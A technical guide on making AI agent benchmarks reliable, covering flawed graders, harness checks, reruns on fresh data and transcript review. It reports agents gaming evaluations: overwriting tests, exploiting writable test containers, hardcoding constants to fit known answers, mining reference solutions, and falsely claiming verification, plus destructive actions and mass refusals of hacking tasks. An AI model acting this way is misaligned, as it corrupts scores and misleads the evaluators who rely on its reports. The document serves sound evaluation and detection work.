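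A grader can also accept signs of an action instead of its effect, as with the false success message that *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* found in MedAgentBench. The grader in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web software, looked for a delay command in a database log without checking that the command had run, so a failed attack could pass. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points, and they corrected the grader.

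An agent sometimes passes a task because of changes that an earlier run left on the test website. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of web agents, found six such successes, and counting them as failures reversed one of its conclusions. An agent whose script did nothing could also have passed those tasks.

An easy way to measure part of the problem is to run an agent that does nothing and count the tasks it passes. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that people might delegate to an assistant, reports that such an agent passed none of its 397 validation tasks. An agent therefore can't pass those tasks by doing nothing, but it might still pass with wrong numbers.

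### The audit of ten benchmarks and the repairs since

Zhu and colleagues published their audit in July 2025. It covered ten widely used benchmarks and looked for two kinds of flaw:

- Seven benchmarks had task flaws, which let an agent succeed without the tested ability or made a task impossible.
- Seven had outcome flaws, which let the grader accept failed work or reject successful work.

All ten also had gaps in how they reported their results. According to the scores on the audit's website, five benchmarks had both kinds of flaw, and only Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, had neither.

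The flaws did not all raise scores:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Accepts an unchanged database when the request is impossible | A do-nothing agent passes 38% of airline and 6% of retail tasks |
| WebArena | Accepts empty replies and surplus text | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| KernelBench | Tests only one shape and memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Lets agents overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
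| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Looks for web page elements that no longer exist | 28 points too low |

The OSWorld figure looks like an upper limit. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%), so the agent would have lost 28 points only if it could otherwise have passed all 13.

Several of these benchmarks have since changed. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the audit's code repository, includes a patch that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring 38% on τ-bench, and another for the broken OSWorld tasks. In March 2026, Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, released *τ³-Bench*, which corrects wrong expected actions and tightens the grading. The announcement gives no score for a do-nothing agent. Princeton University's leaderboard page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks.

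WebArena also has a repaired version, WebArena-Verified. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes its audited tasks and reference answers and its fixed grading rules. In October 2026, *Web$hell* (2026) reported results on 789 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks. *Surfer 2* (2025) had earlier corrected 71 wrong labels in the original WebArena for its own tests.

In a July 2025 update to *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, OpenAI removed the need for internet access during a run but did not mention the unprotected tests, so it is unclear whether they have been fixed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later project hardened KernelBench's grader until the success rate of deliberate attacks fell from 62% to 0%. That result doesn't show whether the new tests also vary the array shapes.

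These repairs do not change scores already published, so an airline score from the original τ-bench is not directly comparable with one from τ³-Bench.

### Are these passes all deliberate cheating?

Kapoor and colleagues write that agents hardcoded plausible solutions "in order to pass unit tests", and they classify hardcoding as "Cheating / Gaming". Hardcoding fits their definition of that category, which does not require proof of intent. They report accuracy checks for their searches for instruction violations and self-checking, but not for their search for cheating.

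Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI consider intent separately from whether a pass was earned. They used language models to sort 3,810 passing attempts into three groups. A pass is legitimate if it shows the ability the task is meant to test, and unearned if it doesn't. They call an unearned pass a violation only if the transcript shows how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to.

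In one violation, the agent had to derive a code from an image and already knew the first six characters of the correct answer. It hardcoded an invented constant into a calculation whose output began with those six. If the characters were hexadecimal digits, a random constant would have matched about once in 17 million tries, so the agent almost certainly chose the constant to fit.

In another attempt, the agent received only the opening lines of a web page, without the list it needed. It still wrote that an artwork was number 17 on the list, said it had verified everything, and passed. Luo and colleagues count this pass as unearned but not as a violation, because there was no evidence that the agent was exploiting a weakness in the grader. That seems right as a judgment about gaming, but the agent's claim to have verified everything was false whatever its motive.

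Deliberate cheating can be common. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, Luo and colleagues confirmed violations on 73% of the compared tasks that Claude Fable 5 passed, 11% of those Fable 5.1 passed and none of those GPT-6 Astra passed. Much of this cheating consisted of finding the reference solution in a project's version history, and the software set-ups differed between models, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a hardcoded value is deliberate.

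Agents also hardcode values for ordinary reasons. Llama 4 Maverick's average age of 0.0 came from error handling, and the model usually corrected it. People make similar mistakes. The web-agent study with the six false successes reports that five conclusions had been typed into its own analysis scripts, which should have computed them.

The most useful evidence is in the steps before and after the value appears:

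| In the transcript | Suggests a mistake | Suggests intent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the value | An earlier calculation, or a default added after a crash | Expected answers, test files or hints about the grade |
| Treatment of other inputs | The same code runs on all inputs | A separate branch runs only on test inputs |
| Reaction to a warning | The agent investigates or misreads it | The agent hides it or removes the check |
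| Final message | The agent calls the value a guess or placeholder | The agent says it computed a value that it made up |

No single row is conclusive. An agent may overlook a failure that its own tools printed. In at least 43 of the 300 failed requests that *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* examined, the agent's test output had named a test that later failed in grading. The absence of suspicious reasoning is also weak evidence, because AISI found that models often wrote nothing about a prohibited action before taking it.

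Readers can also disagree about the same transcript. In the Scale AI study, two authors independently labelled 39 attempts and chose the same group for 31. Five of the eight disagreements were about whether the pass was legitimate, and three were about whether an unearned pass was a violation. One of the two was always harsher. The automated judges matched all 31 agreed labels, but those were probably the easier cases.

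The R Markdown case falls between a mistake and clear gaming. DeepSeek V3 typed in the values after seeing the errors, so it probably did not mistake the values for results. But the published descriptions don't show that it had seen the expected answer or was targeting a weakness in the grader. The o4-mini attempt is similar, except that the model labeled its answers as guesses in the code.

The score is wrong whether the agent forgot to replace a placeholder or hoped that nobody would notice it, because the pass counts as a reproduced result although the agent reproduced nothing. The value of $g$ in the formula is the same in both cases. Intent matters for other decisions, such as whether to trust the agent's reports or how to change its training.

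A script with a bug can still deserve to pass. If the person who needs the invoice total would accept a 3% error, the script was good enough. An agent can also get the right number without earning the pass. When GPT-5 could not run a paper's code on CORE-Bench, it calculated values from the data with a different method. Even if those values were right, they did not show that GPT-5 could reproduce the paper's own analysis, which is what CORE-Bench tests.

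## Building a test harness that makes scripts fail visibly

An evaluator can't stop an agent from hardcoding `range(1000)`, but a well-built harness can expose the mistake through an error message, a suspicious row count or a failed rerun. Building one starts with checking the environment and grader before any agent runs, because a fault in either produces the same zero scores as a broken script.

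### Before the first attempt

The evaluator starts with a reference solution, a script that should solve the task, and runs it in the agent's environment, with the same container image, user account, network access and time limit. The result then goes to the real grader. Running the script on the evaluator's laptop instead can miss problems specific to the agent's environment. In the joint testing exercise, a file that opened in an ordinary web browser was inaccessible from the agent's virtual machine.

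Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, converted more than 80 benchmarks to a format in which every task has an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. When they reviewed the hardest tasks for a new collection, they rejected about a third as broken. In four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark, the converted environment never triggered the events the grader needed, so every attempt timed out, as a reference run would have.

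A grader that accepts only one form of a correct answer can still accept the reference solution. Testing the grader on a second correct solution, written differently, exposes this fault. In CRustBench, which tests translation into the programming language Rust, the grader required one particular hand-written interface and rejected correct programs that used another.

The next run uses an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task except those where leaving everything unchanged is correct. Runs that are almost right are a harder test for the grader. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made such runs in *Veritas* by stopping the reference script early, leaving out its last database change, or corrupting one output file.

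| Test run | Correct result | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Broken environment or overly strict grader |
| Second correct solution in another form | Pass | Grader tied to one form |
| No action | Fail | Grader accepts an empty or unchanged state |
| Claim of success without any work | Fail | Grader relies on the agent's words |
| Reference solution stopped early | Fail | Grader checks too little |
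| Any of these, graded twice | Same grade both times | Grader changes what it measures |

The last row is based on a real fault described in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026). τ-bench's grading function resets the database, replays the reference solution to work out the expected state, and never restores the database as the agent left it. The first grade is unaffected, but Chen's harness graded each attempt again after the session had ended. The second grade therefore compared the reference solution's database with itself, so even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

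Chen replayed the recorded tool calls from 4,320 attempts on a clean database, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's score dropped by 24 to 34 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third, although its original lead was too small to be reliable.

### Names, versions and leftover files

Every path in the instructions needs a check from inside the agent's container, under the agent's user account:

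```bash
for p in /data/customers.csv /data/regions.csv; do
    test -s "$p" || { echo "missing or empty: $p"; exit 1; }
done
```

This would have caught the wrong file name in Intercode's task 79. For an output path, the file should not exist yet, and the grader must look in the exact place given in the instructions.

Names that the instructions leave out are harder to notice. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, tests each answer by calling a function by name, but its prompts don't give the name. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports that when the prompts included the name, the share of exercises that a Qwen model solved at least once in 128 tries rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. The evaluator should therefore also list every name the tests use and look for each one in the instructions.

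Pinning dependencies means fixing the exact version of the container image and of every package, including indirect dependencies. Kapoor and colleagues keep the harness's setup separate from the environment in which the agent runs, because benchmarks often need old package versions that conflict with newer software. They also found that some providers change the weights behind the same model name without notice. Pinning therefore does not fully cover the model, and the harness should at least record the provider and the date.

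The evaluator should also list the files that the agent can read. The first harness for *PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software tests, sometimes left backup files when it modified a program. The transcripts contained signs that agents had opened such files in 383 of 4,800 workspaces. The evaluators deleted the backups, repeated the affected groups of runs, and found no detectable effect on the scores.

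### What every tool result should show

A tool result should include the facts that an agent needs to notice a silent failure. After each command, the harness could add lines like these:

```text
[folder: /app] [exit status: 0]
[files changed: none]
[output: 50 of 1,200 lines; full text in /tmp/out_17.txt]
```

The folder line would have shown GPT-5 that its search for a repository had left it in `/app`. An exit status alone can mislead, as it did when a `sed` command matched nothing and returned zero. The line "Files changed: none" shows that the command edited nothing, and the harness can produce it by comparing the files before and after the command.

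A truncation notice should give the total length and a way to get the rest. That may not be enough, since no agent in the logs Petrova and colleagues examined asked for the second part of a truncated response. Saving the full output to a file at least lets a script read all of it.

Row counts take more work, because the shell can't see what happens to a table inside a Python script. The harness can provide a small library that prints them:

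```python
def merge_logged(a, b, **options):
    result = a.merge(b, **options)
    print(f"merge: {len(a)} and {len(b)} rows in, {len(result)} out")
    return result
```

If a revenue table covers ten years and a cost table covers nine of them, the function prints "merge: 10 and 9 rows in, 9 out". The agent still has to decide whether losing a year is a problem.

No published test seems to measure how much these lines alone reduce silent bugs. But they take little effort to add, and they make the transcript more useful to anyone who later has to explain a failure.

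### Strict shell settings and their limits

The harness can run each shell command with strict settings:

```bash
bash -euo pipefail -c 'the command'
```

With `-e`, the shell stops when a command fails. With `-u`, it treats an undefined variable as an error. With `pipefail`, a test command piped into `tail` still returns an error if the tests fail. Applying these settings to each command separately is safer, because `-e` in a long-lived session closes the whole session at the first failure.

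The settings miss several kinds of failure:

- Bash ignores `-e` for a command that is part of an `if` condition or comes before `&&` or `||`. In `mkdir out && cp data.csv out/; echo done`, the shell still prints "done" if `mkdir` fails.
- Inside a function, `local n=$(count_rows)` hides a failure of `count_rows`, because the exit status is that of `local`.
- `-u` accepts a variable that exists but is empty.
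- If a Python script catches an exception and writes a fallback value, it exits with status zero, so the shell sees a success.

They also cause false alarms. `grep` returns 1 when it finds nothing, which may be the correct result. In `find . -name '*.csv' | head -1`, `head` stops reading after one line, and `find` may then fail because it can no longer write to the pipe. With `pipefail`, the whole pipeline then counts as failed.

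Strict settings can't catch an error when every command succeeds but does the wrong thing, as in GPT-5's attempt to move into a repository. Catching it requires information about the task or the data.

### How RADAR checks an analysis against its data

RADAR is a system from Yan and colleagues that runs an agent's data analysis and compares its steps with what the data contain. It first profiles every file, listing the columns and some of the values and recording whether it read the whole file or only part. A language model then splits the question into the pieces of information needed to answer it, a keyword search ranks the files, and the model selects which to use. The agent receives excerpts with their exact locations.

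From then on, the agent works through eight typed operators, which are tool calls with fixed fields. A database query, for example, must name its input tables and its result. The other operators find files, run shell commands, load a table, combine several tables with matching columns, inspect a column, run Python code and submit an answer. RADAR records the exit status of shell commands and the columns and row counts of tables, so it can check later steps against earlier ones.

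One check concerns filters on text columns. Suppose a column contains $d$ different values and RADAR's inspection tool has returned a list $L$ of them. RADAR treats the list as complete only if

$$0<d\le\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad |L|=|\mathrm{set}(L)|=d,$$

where $\tau$ is the largest number of values that it will list. The second condition means that the list has no repeats and contains all $d$ values. If a query then filters for a value that isn't in the list, RADAR rejects it before it runs and shows the agent the real values. If the column has too many values to list, or the agent has only seen a preview, the query goes ahead.

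RADAR also blocks any query that combines two tables of more than one row each without specifying which rows belong together. The agent must either add a pairing condition or state that the query should return every combination. In the task with the two Top-5 rankings, the check stopped the faulty merge, and the agent then paired the entries by rank.

If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR looks up the values and keys involved and adds them to the output. It doesn't reject the empty result, which can be correct, but leaves the agent to decide whether the query was wrong.

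RADAR may also use a language model to try to fix a step when a query crashes or a file loads strangely. It rejects a repaired query if it uses different data sources from the original, and it keeps both versions in the record.

### What RADAR caught and what it missed

Yan and colleagues ran RADAR on the same 1,054 tasks and with the same model as DS-STAR. Silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR, or from 38.4% to 27.4% of tasks. Runs that delivered nothing also fell, from 84 to 24, so RADAR did not reduce silent errors by delivering fewer answers. On KramaBench, one of the three benchmarks, RADAR cost $1.16 for the whole set, compared with $3.47 for DS-STAR.

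They then removed one part of RADAR at a time:

| | DS-STAR | RADAR | Without the initial exploration | Without checks, feedback and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 | 409 | 377 |
| KramaBench score | 48.4 | 72.3 | 61.6 | 64.6 |
| DA-Code score | 46.4 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| DABStep score | 32.9 | 52.4 | 44.2 | 42.2 |

The comparison within RADAR gives the fairest estimate of the checks' effect, since DS-STAR differs in many other ways. Removing the checks, feedback and repair together added 88 silent errors, but this result doesn't show how much the filter rule or the join rule contributes.

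The checks also depend on the exploration stage, because an agent can load the wrong file and still filter and join it correctly. Without that stage, RADAR made about as many silent errors as DS-STAR, even with every check switched on.

The remaining errors fit this explanation. Wrong transformations fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results, but wrong scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A rule that compares a filter with the column's values can't detect that the agent picked "Canada" for a question about the United States.

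A join with a valid key can also silently drop rows. In the case of the missing year, RADAR didn't block the join, and the problem was found only because the agent inspected the result. RADAR skips its checks when it can't interpret a query, and its published rules seem to cover only database queries, so they probably wouldn't catch a filter written in pandas inside the Python operator.

RADAR scored 80.6% on DABStep's easy tasks, slightly below DS-STAR's 86.1%. Unnecessary interventions might explain this, but the study doesn't identify the cause.

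### When the harness does the agent's work

RADAR selects files and rewrites failed queries, so a score obtained with it reflects both the model and RADAR. This is a reasonable objection to any harness that helps the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in ComtradeBench, a benchmark that requires an agent to download trade records page by page from an unreliable simulated service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest.

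The original scaffold did nearly all of this automatically. It retried failed requests, went through the pages, cleaned the records and submitted them. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader was also faulty. It checked the format and the agent's description of the data, so invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

To separate the two problems, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on a task with duplicate records, using both the original scaffold and a changed one, and graded every submission with both the old grader and a correct one. With the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical data, so even the correct grader gave them the same score. When the models had to do the work themselves, the correct grader gave four of them a perfect score, GPT-4o 0.4, and the other two zero. The old grader gave partial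 credit to Llama 3.3, whose submissions were entirely wrong.

Removing all help distorted the scores in a new way, because the models had to write out the whole cleaned data set in their submission. Llama obtained about 83% of the records in a version where the harness wrote the file, but it submitted nothing when it had to write them out itself. Its score of zero is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles duplicates or failed requests. A harness can take over routine tasks such as writing the file and still leave the tested decisions to the agent.

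The scaffold usually matters less than it did on ComtradeBench. Shi and colleagues ran eight models with two scaffolds each on 54 benchmarks, and the differences between models were 5.2 times as large as those between scaffolds. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a test of finding bugs in interactive software, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 35.0% and 42.5% with five different scaffolds. That 7.5-point gap can still reverse the order of two similar models. Both studies compared whole scaffolds, so they don't show the effect of adding a single feature such as row counts.

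Zhang and colleagues give a usable test for what a score measures. The evaluator lists the decisions that the benchmark claims to measure and checks that the agent makes all of them. If the harness makes any of these decisions, the evaluator should either leave them to the agent or report the score as that of the whole system, including the harness.

| Kind of aid | Examples | Who makes the correction |
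|---|---|---|
| Reports a fact | Current folder, exit status, changed files, row counts, truncation notice, values behind an empty result | The agent |
| Stops a step | Strict shell settings, RADAR's filter and join rules | The agent, after a refusal |
| Makes a choice | Retrying, fetching further pages, removing duplicates, selecting files, rewriting a query | The harness |

For most evaluations, aids that report facts are a sensible default for every model. They can interfere if the benchmark tests whether an agent checks its own work, because an automatic row count gives the agent information it would otherwise have to look for. Aids that stop a step reveal more, because the agent learns from the refusal that something is wrong, and RADAR also gives hints on how to revise the step. Aids that make choices belong in the test only if the deployed system will have them too. Running a sample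 of tasks with and without an aid shows how much of the score depends on it.

### Rerunning the submitted script on fresh data

When the task asks for a script, the harness can run it again after the agent has finished:

1. Copy the script and its list of packages into a new container with a different user name and home folder. Leave behind any results that the agent saved.
2. Run the script on the original data and compare the output with the answer that the agent submitted.
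3. Generate new data, run the script on them and compare the output with the correct answer for those data.

The second step detects an answer that didn't come from the script, and the third detects hardcoded values. A generator can produce both the data and the correct answer from a seed, a number that determines all the random choices:

```python
def make_task(seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
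    n = rng.randint(800, 5000)
    values = [rng.gauss(50 if i < n / 2 else 80, 5) for i in range(n)]
    return values, sum(values) / n
```

Suppose a script averages only the first 1,000 records. If the new file has 900, the script crashes. If it has 3,000, the script prints about 50 when the correct average is about 65, so even a grader with a 10% tolerance rejects it. The generator varies the number of records as well as their values, because new values alone might not reveal the bug. It also varies category names, date ranges, column order and repeated keys for the same reason. The harness should choose the seed after the agent has submitted.

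ComtradeBench generates its records this way, so its repaired grader always has the right answer. For a data set compiled by hand, the evaluator can alter a copy and run the reference solution on it to get the expected answer, but any bug in the reference solution will carry over into that answer.

The instructions have to say that the script will run on other data. An agent that is asked for last year's total and hardcodes the year hasn't made a mistake. For one-off questions like this, the grade should depend on the answer, and a failed rerun is a reason to look at the transcript.

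A script can crash in a clean environment for reasons other than a hardcoded value. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) asked three coding agents for 300 complete projects, each with a full list of the packages it needed. Only 205 ran on a clean machine, and the success rate was much higher for Python (89.2%) than for Java (44.0%). Missing packages caused 10.5% of the failures. Most of the others came from faulty code, including syntax errors and wrong file paths.

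The projects declared about 3 packages on average and used 37 when they ran. Package managers install most indirect dependencies automatically, so this gap is less serious than it looks. But a short list leaves most versions unspecified, so a script may behave differently a few months later. Running the script first in a fresh copy of the agent's original environment and then on a clean machine distinguishes missing packages from other faults.

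The test runner also needs protection against false passes. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, the runner passes a script only if an explicit success signal appears after the last test, so a script that ends early with exit status zero fails. The runner accepted all 421 reference solutions and rejected every deliberately bad program its developers tried, including some that forged the signal. They don't claim it is secure against hostile code.

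The tests should run in a container that the agent has never touched. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known coding benchmarks without solving any task. It worked because the agent or its patch could modify the container where the tests ran.

Reading the script can show which inputs to change. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, lists the numbers and text that appear in both the submission and the tests. A reviewer dismisses common ones such as 0, and the harness then slightly changes the inputs linked to the rest.

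Reading a script without running it can be misleading. In *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026), a language model had to find scripts that copied stored results instead of computing them. It wrongly flagged a script that displayed a file, because it failed to detect that an earlier command in the same script had just created the file. Running the script with the stored results removed would have shown whether it computed its own.

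### Checking grader and harness code written by a model

Evaluators increasingly have a model write the grader, which can contain the same kinds of silent bug as the scripts it judges. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write graders for 222 tasks, using only the instructions and the environment, and tested the graders on 4,993 hidden submissions. Depending on the model, the graders accepted 21% to 70% of the valid submissions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones.

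GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67.4% of valid submissions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. If real attempts were like the test submissions, an agent that solves 60% of tasks would get a measured score of

$$0.6\times0.674+0.4\times0.054=0.426.$$

Most of this loss is easy to prevent. In a separate batch of graders written by GPT-6 Astra, about a third rejected every submission for their task, and these graders caused at least 93% of the wrong rejections. Running a reference solution through each grader once is enough to expose them. The models in the experiment had no reference solution, but an evaluator usually has one.

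The model's own tests are a poor substitute. For one banking task, the grader's list of allowed tools omitted a harmless lookup that the instructions permitted. The model's test submission also omitted the lookup, and even that submission never passed. The finished grader rejected all nine valid solutions.

Yin and colleagues audited the original benchmarks' graders before using them. Besides known-answer runs, they graded each submission repeatedly from the same starting state, and they broke one check at a time to see whether any test submission's grade changed. They removed all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, 35 of them because the code that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes.

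Such audits can also miss faults. Chen planted faults in graders and detected 54 of the 57 combinations of fault and test setting that were distinguishable from the original. The three misses were the same fault in three settings, a grader that caught its own exception and kept running. The audit had recorded that check as "not applicable". An evaluator should investigate such entries, because the bug itself may have prevented the check from running. None of Chen's checks detected a grader that accepts a required number inside a longer one, such as 10 inside 100, so the test submissions should include wrong answers like this.

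The instructions given to the model also affect the grader it writes. The *Veritas* system tells the model what evidence the grader will see, and that the final state counts for more than the agent's claims. In one of its test tasks, a grader from an ordinary scaffold checked only the format of a program's output, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre of a plate. The grader written with Veritas placed damage at known points on the plate and rejected the placeholder. But on Terminal-Bench, Veritas's graders accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

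The evidence on model-written graders is still limited. The two main studies share three authors, and most of their test submissions were constructed. Real attempts may be harder to judge. Neither study shows whether such graders rank agents correctly.

Even less is known about the rest of the harness. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) collected 250 past bugs in the code around models, and its automatically generated tests caught 43 of them, compared with 2 for the best existing method. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) provides 200 reproducible bugs of this kind, which evaluators could use to try out their own tests. Neither collection compares code written by models with code written by people.

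Human review is still necessary. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office work, a coding agent drafts the grader from an expert's scoring rules and looks for mismatches, and experts then inspect the code rule by rule. The agent regenerates the code after this review, so the final version may contain bugs that the experts never saw. The evaluator should therefore do the known-answer runs on the final code and repeat them whenever the grader changes.

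## Finding silent bugs in the records of finished runs

Some silent bugs get past even a careful harness, and an evaluator may also have to judge runs from a harness that someone else built. In both cases, the evidence is in the transcripts. A review can go in this order:

1. Define the bug to look for and check that the logs would show it.
2. Read a sample of passed and failed attempts.
3. Search all the transcripts with simple programs.
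4. Have a language model scan the transcripts.
5. Check the model's labels by hand and correct the count for its errors.
6. Repair the suspected cause and rerun the attempt.

The first five steps can show how common a bug is. Only a rerun shows whether it cost the agent the task.

### Deciding what to look for

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by AISI, CAISI and other evaluators, recommends reading some transcripts first and then narrowing the question until it specifies signals that a program or a reader can detect. "Why did the agent fail?" is too broad for a search. For silent bugs, a usable question might be "Did a script used to produce the answer process fewer records than the task covers?"

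Kirgis and colleagues give four principles for such reviews:

- Choose what the review will test, which can be whether the score reflects ability, whether the ability carries over to real use, or whether the agent did something dangerous.
- Confirm that the logs contain everything the question requires.
- Write a rubric and compare its labels with people's labels, preferably on transcripts that played no part in writing it.
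- Relate the labels to the outcomes, starting with how often the problem occurs in passes and in failures.

The purpose of the review determines which errors it can tolerate. A reviewer who wants to know whether an agent ever deleted a database mainly has to avoid misses, because a person can easily sort through the few alarms. Estimating how many points agents lose to silent bugs requires measuring both misses and false alarms.

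Finding silent bugs requires logs that contain the full text of every script, the outputs as the agent saw them, the submitted files and the grader's decision. The logs should also include runs that ended early. In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs before the analysis, which makes models easier to compare but would also remove every attempt ended by a dropped connection. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of programs that detect agent behaviour, found that some runs cut off by a step limit or server failure had been counted as ordinary failures. It is safer to set such runs aside and report how many there were.

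### Reading passes as well as failures

Reviewers who read only failed attempts can't find a bug that raised the score. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend sampling both passed and failed attempts. They also suggest checking attempts that came close to a limit, passes with suspiciously few steps, and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that stronger agents failed relatively often. Both patterns can point to a faulty task.

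Tasks that an agent passes in some runs and fails in others are especially useful for finding bugs in its scripts. A reader can compare a passing run with a failing one and look for the first point where the two scripts used different data.

A small sample can miss a fairly common bug. If a bug affects a share $r$ of the passes, a random sample of $n$ passes contains no case with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

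$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 30 clean passes, $r$ is about 9.5%, so the sample makes a rate of 15% unlikely but is compatible with 5%. Even this assumes that the reader would recognise every case.

### What to search for when there is no error message

Searching for phrases such as "timeout", as the evaluators in the joint testing exercise did, can't find a bug that prints nothing. Reading the end of the transcript often doesn't reveal one either. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) used human labels for each step of long agent runs. In 84.1% of the failed coding and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. They also found 65 unsafe actions, mostly destructive operations on files, data or databases. A pattern search missed 77% of these actions.

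It is more useful to search the agent's code and compare the sizes of inputs and outputs:

| Search for | Example | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in loops and slices | `range(1000)`, `[:50]`, `head -n 100` | The agent only wanted a preview |
| Typed-in paths | `/home/user/data.csv` | The task names that path |
| Broad exception handlers | `except Exception: price = 0` | The script counts and reports the failures |
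| Sizes that don't match | 1,200 rows loaded, 1,000 processed | The task asks for a subset |
| A result that exactly fills a limit | 50 files found with a cap of 50 | There really are 50 files |

Python's `ast` module can find the first three without running the script:

```python
import ast

def candidates(script):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(script)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.ExceptHandler):
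            if not any(isinstance(n, ast.Raise) for n in ast.walk(node)):
                yield node.lineno, "exception caught, not raised again"
        elif isinstance(node, ast.Constant):
            value = node.value
            if type(value) is int and value >= 10:
                yield node.lineno, f"number {value}"
            elif type(value) is str and "/" in value:
                yield node.lineno, f"possible path {value}"
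```

This program reports 1000 twice for the script that averaged only the first 1,000 of 1,200 records. It also reports many harmless values, so the results need ranking. A number is worth checking if it is smaller than a row count that an earlier command printed.

The program can't detect a join that drops a year or a filter for "United States" in a column that contains "USA", but those bugs show up in the row counts. If the agent never printed the counts, the evaluator can add print statements and rerun the script on the original files.

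*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) shows that silent bugs can make a result suspiciously large or suspiciously small. Agents queried a firm's 415 contact records through the evaluators' tool. If the tool did not recognise a query's syntax, it returned no records, and the agent concluded there was nothing to do. If a query named an unknown field, the tool ignored the filter and returned all 415 records. The evaluators discarded 51 runs after finding these two faults and two others.

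The evaluator's own exception handlers need the same search. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) lists 76 places where a harness and its surrounding code handle errors. At 24 of them, an error would be visible only in the source code. Many of these silent handlers were harmless, but eight could hide a run that had ended in an error or misclassify how it ended.

### UK AISI's review of 6,390 transcripts

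UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each attempted 71 hacking puzzles ten times. The reviewers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the puzzles. They then computed simple statistics for all the transcripts, such as their length and the tools used. Finally, they ran keyword searches and language-model scans.

The reviewers found the largest problem in the statistics. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, anonymised as B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in them were refusals. B4 usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counted the refusals as failures to solve the puzzles. The reviewers also found that two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although it was set to "high". A setting that has little effect but causes no error is easy to miss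 without such counts.

GPT-4.1 checked each transcript one message at a time for a given statement, such as that the task could not be solved with the information provided. Scanning 90 failed attempts cost about £30 per statement and £300 in total. At the same rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts for one statement would cost about £2,130, although successful attempts tend to be shorter and so cheaper to scan.

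This method would have missed most silent bugs in scripts because the scanner read only the models' commentary and never saw the code in their tool calls. For one of the models, more than 75% of the commentary messages were empty. UK AISI found that scanning single messages was more reliable than scanning whole transcripts, but a reader can often spot a wrong limit only by comparing the script with a row count in an earlier message.

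The close reading covered only failed attempts, so it could not find wrong answers that had passed. The reviewers spot-checked the scanner's labels but did not measure its error rates. They also did not establish how many more puzzles the models would have solved without the refusals.

### Scanning with a language model

To find silent bugs, a scanner needs at least the task's instructions, the script, its output and any earlier output that describes the data. That is more than one message but usually much less than the whole transcript. The rubric also has to distinguish bugs from ordinary debugging. For example, it might flag a hardcoded limit if the script's output went into the answer, but ignore the same limit in a preview.

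*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes a scanner built to find cheating, and most of its design would also work for finding silent bugs. Three models read each transcript, along with a rubric, examples, the original grade and the intended solution. Each model returns a justification, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

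CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with an oversensitive scanner, because a person can remove false alarms but won't see what the scanner missed. The scanner became much more reliable when CAISI gave it the intended solution. CAISI also advises keeping the labels from human review to test later versions of the scanner.

Dubois and colleagues recommend asking the scanner for an explanation before its verdict, and for the passage that supports the verdict, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. Some scanners also start solving the task instead of judging the attempt, so the prompt should state their job clearly. Anyone who changes the scanner's model has to validate the whole set-up again.

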